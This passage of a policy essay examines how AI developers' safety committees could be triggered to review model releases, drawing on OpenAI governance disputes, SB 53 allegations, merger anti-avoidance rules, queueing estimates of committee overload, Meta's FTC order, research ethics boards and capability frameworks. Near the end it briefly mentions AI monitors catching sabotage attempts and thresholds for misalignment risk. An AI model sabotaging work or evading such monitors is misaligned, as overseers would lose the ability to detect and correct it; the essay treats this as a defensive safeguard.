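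When a launch includes several features, people passing along the news can easily turn approval of one into approval of all. The directors could have prevented this by asking for the joint board's written decisions, and they had reason to want them. Toner said on a podcast in 2024 that Altman had repeatedly given the directors "inaccurate information about the formal safety processes" at the company (Meyer, 2024, *Sam Altman's reputation gets dragged further into the mud*). OpenAI replied that an independent review had found that the directors did not fire Altman in November 2023 because of concerns about product safety. That may be true, but it doesn't answer Toner's complaint about what the directors were told.

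The sworn evidence comes from Mira Murati, who was OpenAI's chief technology officer at the time. The court heard her recorded testimony on May 6, 2026. According to *Under Threat of Perjury* (Harrison Dupré, 2026), Murati said Altman had told her that OpenAI's legal team had cleared a new model to skip the safety board. When a lawyer asked whether she believed he was telling the truth, she answered "no".

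Hagey reports that the model was GPT-4 Turbo, a faster and cheaper version of GPT-4 that OpenAI announced in November 2023. Al-Sibai, in *This Appears to Be Why Sam Altman Actually Got Fired by OpenAI*, adds that Altman made the claim in a Slack message and that, when Murati asked the lawyer he cited, the lawyer denied having said it. The testimony and the reporting are fairly strong evidence that Altman's statement was wrong, but weaker evidence that he knew it was wrong, since he could have misunderstood the lawyer.

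Murati now runs a competing company, so she has some interest in the outcome. But she testified that she had wanted Altman to remain chief executive, according to Khaleej Times' *In OpenAI trial, former technology chief says Altman sowed 'chaos,' distrust* (2026).

The claim that Altman went on to release GPT-4 Turbo without a safety review is less well supported. The Mendocino Voice (2026) attributes it to Musk's lawyer, Steven Molo. Molo asked David Schizer, an expert on nonprofit governance, to assume it was true, and Schizer said a board could not accept such conduct even if the model turned out to be safe. Schizer was giving his opinion on what directors should tolerate and had no first-hand knowledge of the launch.

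thezvi believes that Altman deserved to lose his job but calls the decision not to send GPT-4 Turbo to the joint board "not crazy". A cheaper version of an approved model might well have qualified for an exemption under a sensible rule. The trouble was that a single message, citing advice that the lawyer denied giving, could apparently settle the question for the company's most senior technical executive.

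### "Experimental" and "not a frontier model"

OpenAI also labelled ChatGPT a free "research preview" when it launched in November 2022, and the directors had no warning. Shivon Zilis, a director at the time, testified that the board "voiced extreme concern" about this, according to Khaleej Times. Zilis works for one of Elon Musk's companies and is the mother of four of his children, but Helen Toner, who has no such ties, has made the same complaint.

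Two disputes in spring 2025 were about documents that developers had promised to publish. In July 2023, OpenAI, Google and five other companies had made a voluntary commitment to the White House to publish reports on "all new significant model public releases within scope". The scope was models more powerful than the industry frontier of the time, and the text gave GPT-4 as an example of a model at that frontier. A company could therefore argue that a release was not new, significant, public or within scope.

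Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro on March 25, 2025, with "Experimental" in its name, first to developers and paying subscribers and within days to anyone with the free Gemini app. It released the model without a model card, the document that describes a model's abilities, limits and safety tests. Google told the news site TechCrunch that the release was experimental, that it had already tested the model for safety, and that it would publish a card when the model became generally available. It published a short card on April 16, about three weeks after launch.

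Google's reading of its commitment was weak. The company had announced Gemini 2.5 as "our most intelligent AI model" and released it in a free app, so it is hard to argue that the release wasn't significant or public. The "experimental" label didn't exempt the model, because the commitment wasn't limited to finished products. However, the commitment didn't specify when a report was due, so Google could say that it had kept its promise a little late.

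OpenAI released GPT-4.1 through its API on April 14, 2025, without a system card, the report it usually publishes on a model's safety testing. A spokesperson told TechCrunch that the model was "not a frontier model" and wouldn't get one. This was true if "frontier" means the most capable models a company has, since OpenAI's best reasoning models were more capable overall. But GPT-4.1 was a large step up from GPT-4o, the model that many customers were using. It solved about 55% of the problems on a standard test of software engineering, compared with 33% for GPT-4o.

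The 2023 commitment is unclear about whether OpenAI owed a report on GPT-4.1, because its frontier could be fixed or moving. GPT-4.1 was clearly beyond the 2023 frontier, so OpenAI owed a report if the frontier stayed there, but probably not if it moves as better models come out. The choice between a fixed and a moving frontier also matters for a committee's trigger. With a moving frontier, a developer can release a long series of models that are each slightly weaker than its best one and never ask for approval, even though every one of them would have been the most powerful in the world two years earlier.

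The disputes were over documents that take a few weeks of staff time at most. If a developer will argue over publishing a report, it seems likely to argue harder over a duty that could stop a launch. Both companies may still have run all their tests, and it's quite possible that they were busy rather than evasive.

### OpenAI's risk tiers under SB 53

By 2026 some of these promises had become law, and SB 53 required large developers to follow their published safety frameworks. The Midas Project, a nonprofit that monitors AI companies, alleges that OpenAI has violated this requirement at least three times, with the GPT-5.6 preview in June, GPT-5.6's public launch in July and the launch of GPT-6 Astra in September.

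OpenAI's framework from May calls for assessing each new model in four risk categories, including loss of control, and assigning it a tier from one to three in each. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases*, found no tiers in the published documents for any of the three releases. OpenAI replied that it was "confident" in its compliance. It said its older Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of its approach, and the newer document explains how its practices fit particular regulations.

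In its reported reply, OpenAI doesn't deny that the three releases triggered a duty, and seems to say that it met the duty through its usual assessments. Not denying this is sensible for the two public launches, because both models were new and anyone could use them. The dispute is then about what the duty requires, including whether OpenAI had to publish the tiers or only assign them. The Midas Project can't see whether OpenAI assigned them privately.

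If the June preview fell under SB 53's exception for evaluation, it wasn't a deployment, and one of the three allegations would be much weaker. OpenAI didn't make this argument in its reported reply. It had published a system card for the preview, which suggests that it treated the preview as a release.

An earlier complaint was more directly about a trigger. In February 2026 the Midas Project accused OpenAI of releasing GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, without safeguards that its framework required for models rated "High" in cybersecurity. OpenAI said that the safeguards were necessary only if the model could also work by itself for long periods, and that the framework's wording was ambiguous. OpenAI had written that wording and, under SB 53, was also the first to interpret it.

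No court has ruled on these allegations, but they show that when a developer has to publish its criteria, outsiders can compare the framework with the documents for each launch and point to what is missing. Outsiders couldn't have done this for the India test.

### Borrowing from merger law

The Hart-Scott-Rodino rules include a provision against avoidance, 16 CFR 801.90. If companies use a transaction or other device "for the purpose of avoiding the obligation to comply", the authorities disregard it and apply the act to the substance of the deal.

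In one of the regulation's examples, a chain has twenty hardware stores, each a separate company. The buyer and seller sign five contracts for four stores each and complete them on five successive days, to keep each contract below the threshold. The rule treats the five contracts as one purchase, so the companies must notify the government and wait.

The rule also covers deals made through a third party. When Canon bought Toshiba's medical equipment business in 2016 for about $6 billion, the companies placed the voting shares with a specially created company, which paid only a nominal sum for them. Canon paid almost the whole price at once and received an option on the shares. The Justice Department argued that this arrangement was designed to get Toshiba its money before the waiting period ended. Canon and Toshiba settled in 2019 for $2.5 million each, without admitting wrongdoing. That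 is a very small deterrent for a $6 billion sale, so the size of the penalty matters as much as the rule's wording.

A clause to prevent this kind of avoidance might read: "The developer shall apply the trigger to the substance of what it does, disregarding any label, division of steps or arrangement with another person that has avoiding sign-off as a main purpose." The committee, rather than management, should make the final decision on how the clause applies.

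Motive is hard to prove, so the drafter should rely on it as little as possible. Regulators usually don't need to know why a developer chose a label. If the law ignored product labels, Gemini 2.5 Pro would have been a public release because the public could use it. Ignoring labels wouldn't have decided the GPT-4.1 dispute, because "frontier" is a matter of degree and has no definite meaning until the law defines it by something measurable, such as a score or an amount of computing.

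A rule can also add steps together automatically. Under the merger rules, assets that a buyer acquires from the same seller within 180 days generally count as one purchase. A trigger could count everyone who gained access to a model, or to a close variant of it, in the previous 180 days. The four previews of 80 people would then count as 320 users, over the limit of 100, whatever the developer intended. Small updates need to be compared with the reviewed baseline instead, because they can accumulate for longer than any fixed period.

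### Partners, reasons and call-in

To stop developers from avoiding review through partners, a law could treat a partner's or affiliate's use of a model as the developer's own if the developer supplied the model. In the India case, this would have made OpenAI responsible for a test it reportedly opposed. That seems harsh, but only OpenAI could have insisted on a contract forbidding Microsoft to give users access to a model before the joint board had approved it. The law could give the developer a defence if it had such a contract, learned of the breach late and reported it promptly. The partner should also be liable, because it can ignore the contract if it holds its own copy of the weights.

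Published weights need an exception, since a developer can't answer for everyone who downloads a model.

Requiring written reasons for every "no review needed" decision is probably the easiest remedy. The record could be one page stating what the developer is about to do, which part of the trigger might apply, why it doesn't, and who decided. Anyone relying on a lawyer's advice would attach it. If Altman had needed a signed note from the lawyer for GPT-4 Turbo, the disagreement would have come out before anyone acted on his message. The committee should receive the records within a day or so, and anyone who knowingly files a false one should face a personal penalty.

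Writing down the reasons for a decision won't prevent an honest mistake, as the evaluation of San Onofre's steam generators showed. It also won't help if nobody realises there is a decision to record, as when a team adds customers to a preview one at a time.

The committee needs a call-in power, the right to review an action that the trigger does not list. Britain's National Security and Investment Act 2021 combines a list with a call-in power. Buyers must notify the government of certain deals in listed fields, which include AI. The government can also call in other deals if it reasonably suspects a risk to national security, normally within six months of learning about them and no more than five years after completion.

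A safety committee would need much shorter time limits. It might have ten working days after receiving a written record, and longer if the developer never sent one. Any two members should be able to call in an action, since a majority might include people close to management. The developer would have to pause the action while the committee decided, except for urgent security fixes.

A call-in power depends on someone telling the committee what a firm is doing. McCauley learned what had happened in India only because an employee happened to speak to her, so the law should protect staff who report directly to the committee. The power is also nearly useless once a model's weights are public, so publishing them should always require advance sign-off.

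### The cost in legal uncertainty

All these remedies make it harder for a developer to tell whether a release needs review. An engineer can tell whether a bare rule such as "sign-off before public launch" applies, but would need a lawyer to interpret a clause on substance and purpose, and the lawyer may not be sure either. A developer that limits a preview to 90 people could be avoiding a limit of 100, or it might only have had 90 suitable testers. Large developers can afford the legal advice, but a smaller one may delay or drop a harmless preview.

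Call-in powers have the same problem. In 2021 the biotechnology company Illumina bought Grail, a maker of cancer tests that had no sales in Europe, so the deal fell below the turnover thresholds for notification in the EU. The European Commission reviewed the deal anyway at the request of national authorities, prohibited it, and fined Illumina €432 million for completing it before the review ended. In September 2024 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the Commission had no power to review the deal, partly because companies must be able to tell in advance which authority to notify. Illumina had already spun off Grail by then, after also losing in American proceedings.

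Merger lawyers can work with the American anti-avoidance rule partly because they can ask how it applies. Staff at the Federal Trade Commission give informal answers on whether a planned deal needs notification, and the agency publishes many of them with the names removed. A safety committee could do the same for product teams, answering within five working days and keeping to its answer as long as the facts it received were complete. Over time, the answers would clarify what triggers review, but they would also show developers how close they can get without triggering it. The committee should therefore be free to change its interpretation for future cases, though never for an action it has already cleared.

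## How broad definitions overload a committee

A very broad trigger could end most arguments about avoidance. If a law required sign-off for "any new or changed model, whoever uses it", a developer would gain nothing by relabelling a launch or splitting it up, and its engineers would rarely need a lawyer to tell them whether they needed approval. But the committee would then have to divide its limited time between the dangerous changes and every harmless one.

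### Delay, shallow review and delegation

Delay is the easiest of the three effects to detect. If the committee records the date of each request and each decision, anyone with access to the log can see whether decisions slow down as requests increase. Delay harms safety as well as business, because people keep using the old version while a better one waits. It also makes avoiding review more attractive, so a very broad trigger can bring back some of the behaviour it was meant to stop.

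A committee can shorten its queue by spending less time on each case. Signs of this would be fewer hours of reading, fewer questions to staff, approvals in batches, and faults discovered after approval even though the evidence was in the file. A falling refusal rate is weaker evidence, because developers may have learned to fix problems before they apply. A state inspector could test the committee more directly by occasionally adding a file with a deliberate, serious fault to its queue.

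The committee can also pass cases to staff or software and approve whatever they recommend. This isn't always bad, because a specialist with a week may judge a model better than a director with ten minutes. But sign-off becomes a formality when nobody with the power to refuse has looked at the case. If staff recommendations are wrong 2% of the time, members who check them should disagree about ten times in 500 cases, so no disagreements at all would be a bad sign. OpenAI's committee does fairly well here, given the delays Zico Kolter described in court, but he didn't say how many cases the committee had reviewed.

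### One developer's year

Anthropic brought out at least 11 Claude models and variants in the twelve months to early December 2026: four Opus models (4.6, 4.8, 5 and 5.5), Mythos Preview, and three pairs of Fable and Mythos models (5, 5.1 and 5.2). The table shows the estimated number of events each trigger would have produced, assuming that each Fable and Mythos pair shares one set of weights, as the first pair does.

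| Trigger | What it adds | Events in the year |
|---|---|---|
| Public launch | Four Opus and three Fable models | 7 |
| Any use by outsiders | Mythos Preview and three later Mythos models | 11 |
| Announced changes to access or safeguards | Two changes to Project Glasswing and a new classifier for Fable 5 | 14 |
| First internal use of new weights | Eight sets of weights | 22 |
| Any change to a prompt, tool or safeguard | One change a week to each of three products | At least 156 more |

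The first four rows are minimums because they leave out smaller models and changes that Anthropic didn't announce. The last row is an assumption, since developers don't publish most of these changes. It is probably low for a company whose engineers alter prompts and filters whenever they find a problem.

### A committee that completes 26 reviews a year

Suppose a committee can complete 26 full reviews a year, or one every two weeks. A standard formula from queueing theory, the mathematics of waiting lines, gives the average time from request to decision, in years:

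average time = 1/(capacity − arrivals)

With six events a year, a case takes an average of 1/(26 − 6) of a year, or about 18 days. The review takes 14 of those days, so a case waits only about four days for its turn.

With 20 events a year, the committee can still complete reviews faster than requests arrive, but the average rises to 61 days because requests come in bunches and the committee can't save idle time for busy periods. With 150 events a year, there is no stable average because the backlog grows by 124 cases each year.

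| Cases sent to full review each year | Average time to a decision | Share taking more than 90 days |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 18 days | Under 1% |
| 15, after staff screen 150 | 33 days | 7% |
| 20 | 61 days | 23% |
| 150 | Grows without limit | Nearly all, eventually |

When the committee is near capacity, small errors in the forecast greatly change the delay. Anthropic's 22 events would produce an average delay of 91 days, about 50% longer than the 61 days for 20 events. A developer that loses $5 million in sales each week would lose about $30 million more from a 61-day delay than from an 18-day one.

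The formula assumes that requests arrive at random and independently, the committee handles one case at a time, review lengths vary widely around a two-week average, and the system has run long enough to settle down. None of this is quite true of an AI company. Developers often launch related products together or hurry to answer a competitor, so requests bunch more than they would at random. A disciplined committee could reduce delays by keeping its reviews to a similar length. If every review took exactly 14 days, the average for 20 events would fall from 61 days to about 37.

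The formula also treats the committee's speed as fixed, but members with a growing backlog will probably read faster. To keep up with 150 cases a year, they would have to finish each in less than two and a half days instead of 14. The log might then show no delay even though the quality of review had fallen sharply.

Screening cases before full review also takes effort. If the committee screens all 150 cases itself, and each screening takes a twentieth of the effort of a full review, screening uses the equivalent of 7.5 reviews and leaves capacity for 18.5. With 15 cases going to full review, the average time is then about 104 days, compared with 33 if other people do the screening. The 33-day figure depends on staff whom the formula doesn't count, and on those staff recognising the dangerous cases. If 10 of the 150 cases are dangerous and the screeners catch nine, one dangerous case goes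 ahead each year without the committee knowing.

### The order against Facebook

The closest precedent for a trigger this broad comes from privacy law. The US Federal Trade Commission accused Facebook of breaking an earlier privacy settlement. Under the resulting *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2019), Facebook paid $5 billion and agreed to review the privacy risks of "each new or modified product, service, or practice" that involved users' information before introducing it, however small the change.

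The order required an assessment and a recorded decision in every case, but a full written report only for cases with a material risk. Such cases included products for children, products that handled health or financial data, and material changes in how Facebook shared information. The report had to list the safeguards Facebook had considered and rejected, with reasons.

Facebook, which renamed itself Meta in 2021, also had to set up a committee of independent directors that would meet at least four times a year. The committee got briefings from management, met privately with an outside assessor, and had a say over the assessor's appointment and removal, but it didn't get a vote on individual products. The company reviewed too many products for that to be practical. Meta's *Investing in Privacy* (2024) gives an average of 1,200 privacy reviews a month, and Protti's *Reflecting on Meta’s $8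 Billion Investment in Privacy* (2025) gives 1,400. Meta's current *Privacy progress update* puts the average at 1,800, although the process now covers other risks too, which may explain part of the increase.

At 1,800 cases a month, a committee that met quarterly and voted on every case would have 5,400 to decide at each meeting. In an eight-hour meeting, the directors would have about five seconds per case.

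Outsiders know little about how good the reviews are. Protiviti, the consulting firm that assessed the privacy programme, reported in July 2021 that the programme's foundations were in place but that "substantial additional work is required" (quoted in the FTC's *Order to Show Cause Why the Commission Should Not Modify the Order*, 2023). The public version of the order omits the findings on product reviews. Protti (2021), Meta's chief privacy officer for products, gave a milder summary in *Completing a Six-Month Independent Privacy Assessment*, calling the recommendations normal for a young programme of such complexity. In the headings of its *Response to the Commission’s Preliminary Findings of Fact* (2024), Meta asserts that it had dealt with all the 2021 findings and that the 2023 assessment affirmed the programme's design. These claims rest on the company's word, because the public version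 contains almost none of the supporting text.

Meta meanwhile gave more of the work to software. An earlier edition of its *Privacy Progress Update* describes reusing past reviews of similar projects to speed up new ones. In May 2025, *Meta plans to replace humans with AI to assess privacy* (Allyn and Bond, 2025) reported on internal documents showing that Meta planned to automate up to 90% of its risk assessments, and that human review would no longer be the default. A product team would fill in a questionnaire and usually get an "instant decision" listing the risks and the requirements to meet. The team itself would then confirm that it had met them.

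Meta replied that it was automating only low-risk decisions and auditing the results. But the documents Allyn and Bond saw show that the company was also considering automation in sensitive areas, including AI safety and risks to young people. Zvika Krieger, a former director of responsible innovation at Meta, told them that some earlier self-assessments had become "box-checking exercises that miss significant risks". Krieger objected only to pushing automation too far.

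That October, Meta cut more than 100 jobs in its risk team, according to The Week's *More than 100 risk team employees let go amid AI push* (2025), which relays a New York Times report. Software would review low-risk updates, which people would audit later, and people would still review new or high-risk products. The reason given in an internal memo, quoted in Fox Business' *Meta cuts 600 jobs amid AI expansion push*, was that "we don't need as many roles in some areas as we once did". By March 2026 the change was company policy. Protti (2026) writes in *How AI Is Ushering in the Next Era of Risk Review* that AI usually does the first pass, experts check it, and manual processes should be "the fallback — not the default".

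This is good evidence that a company with a legal duty to review everything will eventually have software do most of it, but weaker evidence that the breadth of the duty was the cause. Meta also wanted to launch products faster than its competitors, and it might have automated even a much smaller workload. No one has published figures on whether the software misses more than people did, and software is at least consistent and doesn't get tired. But even if Meta meets its automation target, the remaining 10% of cases would come to about 2,160 a year at the current volume, far too many for a committee of directors.

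The FTC wasn't satisfied, and in 2023 it proposed a stricter order that would bar Meta from introducing any new or modified product until the assessor confirmed that the privacy programme had no material gaps. A law firm objected in *FTC attempts end run to ban Meta from monetizing minors data* (2023) that this would make the assessor "the master of all new launches". A Meta spokesman called the FTC's action a "political stunt" (JD Supra, *In this corner, the U.S. Federal Trade Commission (FTC)*, 2023). The proposal hasn't taken effect, and the two sides were still in court in April 2026 (MLex, *US asks court to reject Meta’s renewed attempt to stop reopening*, 2026).

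"Master" is an exaggeration, since the assessor would have judged the review process rather than each product. This is a clever way to avoid overload because one certificate covers thousands of launches, but one serious gap in the process stops them all. At 1,800 reviews a month, a gap that took 30 days to fix would hold up about 1,800 changes, most of them harmless. An assessor who knew this might hesitate to call any gap material. A safety committee that certified a developer's review process instead of its models would face the same problem.

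### Research ethics boards

Boards that review research on human subjects have long struggled with overload. The inspector general of the US health department concluded in *Institutional Review Boards* (1998) that these boards "review too much, too quickly, with too little expertise".

Three years later, Ellen Roche, a healthy 24-year-old volunteer, died after inhaling a chemical in an asthma study at Johns Hopkins University. Federal investigators found that the university's review boards did not discuss most new proposals individually at a full meeting, and that the board that approved this study had not obtained published evidence that the chemical could damage the lungs. The government briefly suspended nearly all federally funded human research at the university. The board might have missed the danger even after a full discussion, but its procedure made it less likely that anyone would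 look for it.

American rules sort research on human subjects into three categories. Exempt studies, such as many anonymous surveys, need no continuing oversight by the review board, although universities usually have someone other than the researcher confirm the exemption. In expedited review, one or more experienced members review the study instead of the whole board. This covers listed types of low-risk research and minor changes to already approved studies, which are a useful comparison for model updates. All other studies go to a meeting of the full board.

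An expedited reviewer can approve a study or ask for changes, but only the full board can reject it. A safety committee could copy this rule so that one member can clear routine cases but can't reject a project alone. Whoever delegates still has to trust the reviewer to refer difficult cases to the full committee, because the committee won't review a mistaken approval.

The categories save the full board's time, but they don't guarantee speed or consistency. Lee Green and colleagues sought approval for the same low-risk study at 43 clinics for American veterans, and reported the results in *Impact of Institutional Review Board Practice Variation on Observational Health Services Research* (2006). One site exempted the study, ten gave it expedited review, 31 required full review, and one rejected it as too risky. The time to approval ranged from 52 to 798 days, with a median of 286. The researchers'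 staff spent about 4,680 hours on the process, and most of the resubmissions boards demanded were to change the wording of consent forms.

Those delays come from one unusually large study under an older system, so they are a poor guide to how long a single committee inside an AI company would take. The disagreement between boards is more relevant. If 43 groups of trained reviewers can't agree on how to classify a simple study, a developer's staff will probably disagree about how to classify a new coding agent.

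It is also hard to tell how much protection the reviews provide. Abbott and Grady found 43 empirical studies of American boards for *A Systematic Review of the Empirical Literature Evaluating IRBs* (2011), but hardly any tried to measure whether the boards protected participants. In 2017, the government reduced the workload by narrowing the trigger for review. The revised rules dropped the yearly re-review of most low-risk studies.

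### Would more reviewers help?

Supporters of a broad trigger can reply that overload is only a staffing problem, since frontier developers spend billions of dollars on computing and can afford a few dozen more reviewers.

The reply is right about delay. To decide 150 cases a year in an average of 18 days, a committee needs the capacity for 170 reviews a year, about six and a half times as many as before. Seven panels that each complete 26 reviews a year would take an average of about 20 days if they took cases from a shared list. If the cases were instead divided evenly at random among separate lists, the average would be about 80 days, because one panel could be idle while another had five cases waiting. The drafter would therefore need to specify a shared list.

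Extra panels create problems that the queue formula doesn't capture. If each of the seven panels had four members, as OpenAI's committee had in 2025, the developer would need 28 people with the independence and knowledge to veto a frontier model, and they would all need to apply the same standard. Ziosi and colleagues describe a "notable lack of stable scientific consensus" in managing the risks of frontier AI, so the panels might differ as widely as the veterans' clinics did. The developer would soon learn which panel was the most lenient. And if different panels approved successive updates, they might all miss how far the model had moved from the reviewed baseline.

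Meta's experience suggests that more employees can prepare and screen cases but can't consider them on the directors' behalf. In early 2025 the company had more than 3,000 people working on privacy and had spent over $8 billion on its privacy programme since 2019. It could review 1,400 changes a month, but its committee of directors still received only briefings. If a legislature wants a small group of accountable people to make the final decision, it has to limit the number of cases that reach them, perhaps with a graded trigger or pre-approved plans for routine changes. If it is content for employees to decide, hiring more staff works much better, but management appoints and promotes those employees.

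### Urgent safety fixes

A trigger that covers every change also covers repairs. OpenAI began undoing the GPT-4o update that made the model flatter users within days of releasing it. If the repair had needed a full review, people would have used the faulty version until well into May 2025 at the queue's average of 18 days, or until late June at 61 days.

Moving urgent cases to the front of the queue wouldn't solve this. Suppose the committee with 20 ordinary cases a year also gets two urgent ones and drops everything else when they arrive. The urgent cases still take about 15 days, because a full review takes two weeks however soon it starts. The ordinary cases take 99 days on average instead of 61. Fixes therefore need a carefully worded exemption from prior approval.

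The FTC's *Proposed Decision and Order* for Meta contains two exemptions of this kind. The first would let Meta fix security vulnerabilities promptly and make code fixes "necessary to maintain existing functionality", as long as they introduced no new product. This exemption suits ordinary software better than AI models, because a safeguard often removes some functionality, as Anthropic's new classifier for Fable 5 did. The second would let Meta release a new product whose sole purpose was to protect users' information, but only with 30 days' notice and the assessor's written approval, which is far too slow for an emergency.

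Research ethics rules have better wording. Researchers normally need their review board's approval before changing a study, except when the change is "necessary to eliminate apparent immediate hazards" to the participants. This exception depends on the danger rather than the type of change, so it would cover a new filter, changed instructions or the complete withdrawal of a model.

A developer could abuse an exemption for urgent fixes by adding a profitable feature to one. Even an honest developer may introduce a new fault by retraining a model in a hurry to stop another. The law could limit the exemption to steps that the developer can quickly undo, such as blocking requests, removing a tool or closing accounts. Returning to the reviewed baseline should not need a new vote unless the committee has since found a fault in it. Retraining would normally need approval, but the developer could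 use a filter or the old version while it waited.

The developer should tell the committee about a fix within a day and explain the hazard. The fix should stay in place until the committee decides. Making it expire after 30 days unless the committee approves it would encourage the developer to bring its case promptly, but if an overloaded committee missed the deadline, the developer would have to remove the safeguard and the danger would return. The penalty for late paperwork should fall on the developer instead.

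Some emergencies require loosening a safeguard. For instance, a new filter might block advice on what to do after a child swallows bleach. Withdrawing the filter would be simplest, but it could bring back the weakness the filter was built to fix. Two committee members on call could approve an exception within 24 hours and report it to the next full meeting. They would have little evidence, so the exception should cover only the requests that caused the emergency.

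## Triggers graded by risk and triggers based on capability

If a committee can complete only 26 full reviews a year, it should use them on the actions that could do the most harm. A graded trigger makes this possible by setting four levels of approval. Full sign-off requires a vote of the whole committee. Quick review lets one or two members approve an action within days. Notice only lets the developer go ahead once it has told the committee. Exempt actions need neither approval nor notice.

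An action's level can depend on how easily the developer could reverse it, how many people and systems it reaches, and how much more capable the model is than the reviewed baseline. Combining these into an average score works badly because a low mark for one property can offset a high mark for another. Suppose a drafter marks each property from 0 to 3 and requires full sign-off for an average of 2 or more. Publishing the weights of a model that millions of customers already use might score 3 for irreversibility, 2 for extra reach and 0 for new capability, an average of 1.7. A new version of a chatbot might score 1, 3 and 2, an average of 2. The committee would vote on the chatbot but not on the weights, even though the developer can withdraw only the chatbot.

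If the highest mark decided the level instead, the committee would have to vote on a spelling correction in an app with 500 million users, because the app's reach alone would score 3. A list of named actions avoids both problems. American biologists have worked under such a list since 1976.

### The NIH Guidelines

The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) funds most of the country's public medical research. Its *Guidelines for Research Involving Recombinant or Synthetic Nucleic Acid Molecules* cover experiments in which scientists join DNA from different sources or make it artificially. Each institution has a biosafety committee of at least five people, two of them from outside the institution. The April 2024 version of the guidelines sorts experiments into six categories.

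| Category | Example | Who must approve | When |
|---|---|---|---|
| III-A | Giving a microbe resistance to a drug, where it doesn't acquire the resistance naturally and this could make a disease harder to control | NIH director and the biosafety committee | Before the experiment starts |
| III-B | Cloning genes for extremely potent toxins | An NIH office and the biosafety committee | Before the experiment starts |
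| III-C | Transferring the material into human volunteers | Biosafety committee | Before the first volunteer enrols |
| III-D | Most work that modifies disease-causing microbes | Biosafety committee | Before the experiment starts |
| III-E | Low-risk work that no other category covers | Biosafety committee | Notice on starting, review afterwards |
| III-F | DNA that is not inside any cell, organism or virus | Nobody | No notice needed |

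The guidelines set a separate approval deadline for each category. A team planning a trial on volunteers needs approval before enrolling them, so it can do laboratory preparation first. In category III-E, a researcher registers the experiment on the day it starts and the committee reviews the registration later, so low-risk work does not have to wait for a committee meeting.

The level of review depends on the organism as well as the technique. NIH sorts microbes into four risk groups, and the same cloning method can require prior approval when used on a dangerous virus but not on a harmless laboratory strain. A safety committee could likewise treat the same action differently for a weak model and a strong one.

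Any experiment the guidelines don't list falls into III-E by default, so a researcher with an unusual experiment can begin at once. This is fairly safe in a field with decades of experience, where basic containment rules still apply. It would be a poor default for AI, where a case may be unlisted because nobody had seen the capability before.

The guidelines also have a gap that a drafter could easily reproduce, because they apply to techniques. A laboratory that bred drug-resistant bacteria by exposing them to the drug would fall outside category III-A, however dangerous the result. Until 2013 the guidelines didn't fully cover synthetic DNA either, and NIH had to amend them. An AI rule that listed "fine-tuning" would have the same gap as soon as developers found another way to change a model.

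NIH's main sanction is to withdraw its funding, so a private company that takes no federal money can ignore the guidelines. The guidelines are good evidence that scientists can sort thousands of projects into risk levels and still do their research, but much weaker evidence that the same system would restrain a company with billions of dollars at stake.

### Capability levels in company frameworks

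A capability trigger gives the committee authority once a model can do something dangerous, even if the developer has no plans to release it. Most large developers already use the idea. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) reports that nine of twelve published company policies set capability thresholds and eight had conditions for halting development.

OpenAI's April 2025 framework, still the basis of its approach, has two levels. In biology, a model is "High" if it meaningfully helps novices create known threats, and "Critical" if, for example, it lets an expert develop a highly dangerous new one. A High model needs adequate safeguards before deployment, while a Critical model needs them during development, even if OpenAI doesn't intend to deploy it.

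Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in the version that took effect in July, combines a regular schedule with capability conditions. The company publishes a risk report every three to six months. It also produces a separate analysis when it publicly deploys a model significantly more capable than those it has already analysed, or within 30 days of determining that an internal model poses significantly greater risks from misalignment or automated research.

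Version 3.0 of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework (September 2025) uses "Critical Capability Levels", at which a model could pose a heightened risk of severe harm without countermeasures.

| Framework | What leads to a review | When | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, July 2026 | The calendar, a much more capable public model, or a much riskier internal one | Up to 30 days after the company recognises an internal model's risk | Chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer |
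| OpenAI, April 2025 | A plausible chance of crossing a threshold | Before deployment at High, during development at Critical | Chief executive or a delegate |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | A model reaching a Critical Capability Level | Before external launch, and before large-scale internal use for the most advanced AI research levels | A company governance body |

In ordinary cases, none of the three frameworks requires an independent committee's vote. Anthropic's has one exception. The company's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body that helps choose the board, must approve a risk report if the decision to proceed relies heavily on comparisons with the risks from other developers' models. This trigger is odd because it depends on the argument management chooses to make.

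Capability triggers can give a committee authority well before a launch. On August 7, 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that the company had concluded the night before that it could not rule out Critical hacking ability in the unreleased Astra. GPT-6 Astra launched in September, so a committee whose authority depended on capability would have had several weeks' more notice than one whose authority began at launch.

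The level for automated AI research is the hardest to define. Anthropic counts it as reached if its models could replace all of its research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if progress doubles for reasons that plausibly include automation. For example, if more computing and better methods normally multiply effective compute by 9 in a year, doubled progress would fit two years' growth into one and multiply it by 81. In July Anthropic revised this definition and conceded that the threshold "has proven difficult to operationalize". AI that greatly speeds up research no longer counts if other factors slow research enough to keep the overall rate of progress constant.

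*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) reports that Anthropic then declared the threshold met in a filing of November 10, based on expected future models "rather than on what we have observed from current models". The system card for Mythos 5.2, dated the previous day, had concluded that this model did not meet the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. As Zinner points out, both documents can be right. But a committee with authority over "a model that reaches the threshold" would have had no model to review, so a statute should also let the developer's overall rate of progress trigger a review.

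### Perplexity as a common limit

Each developer writes its own levels, which makes them hard to compare. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), proposed a shared measure on November 22. Pachocki argues that most AI techniques harness abilities that come from one simple process, training a model to predict a very large body of data. The measure records how well it predicts:

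loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln p(i), and perplexity = e^loss

Here p(i) is the probability the model gave to the token that came next, and N is the number of tokens. Better models have lower perplexity. A model that gives every correct token a probability of one in seven has a perplexity of 7, the same as a random pick among seven equally likely tokens.

Developers would agree on limits based on perplexity and other measurements, and would cross each limit only after their ability to understand and monitor AI had reached a concrete milestone. For example, a developer might stop at a perplexity of 7 until its monitors caught 99% of the sabotage attempts in a test, and then continue to 6.8.

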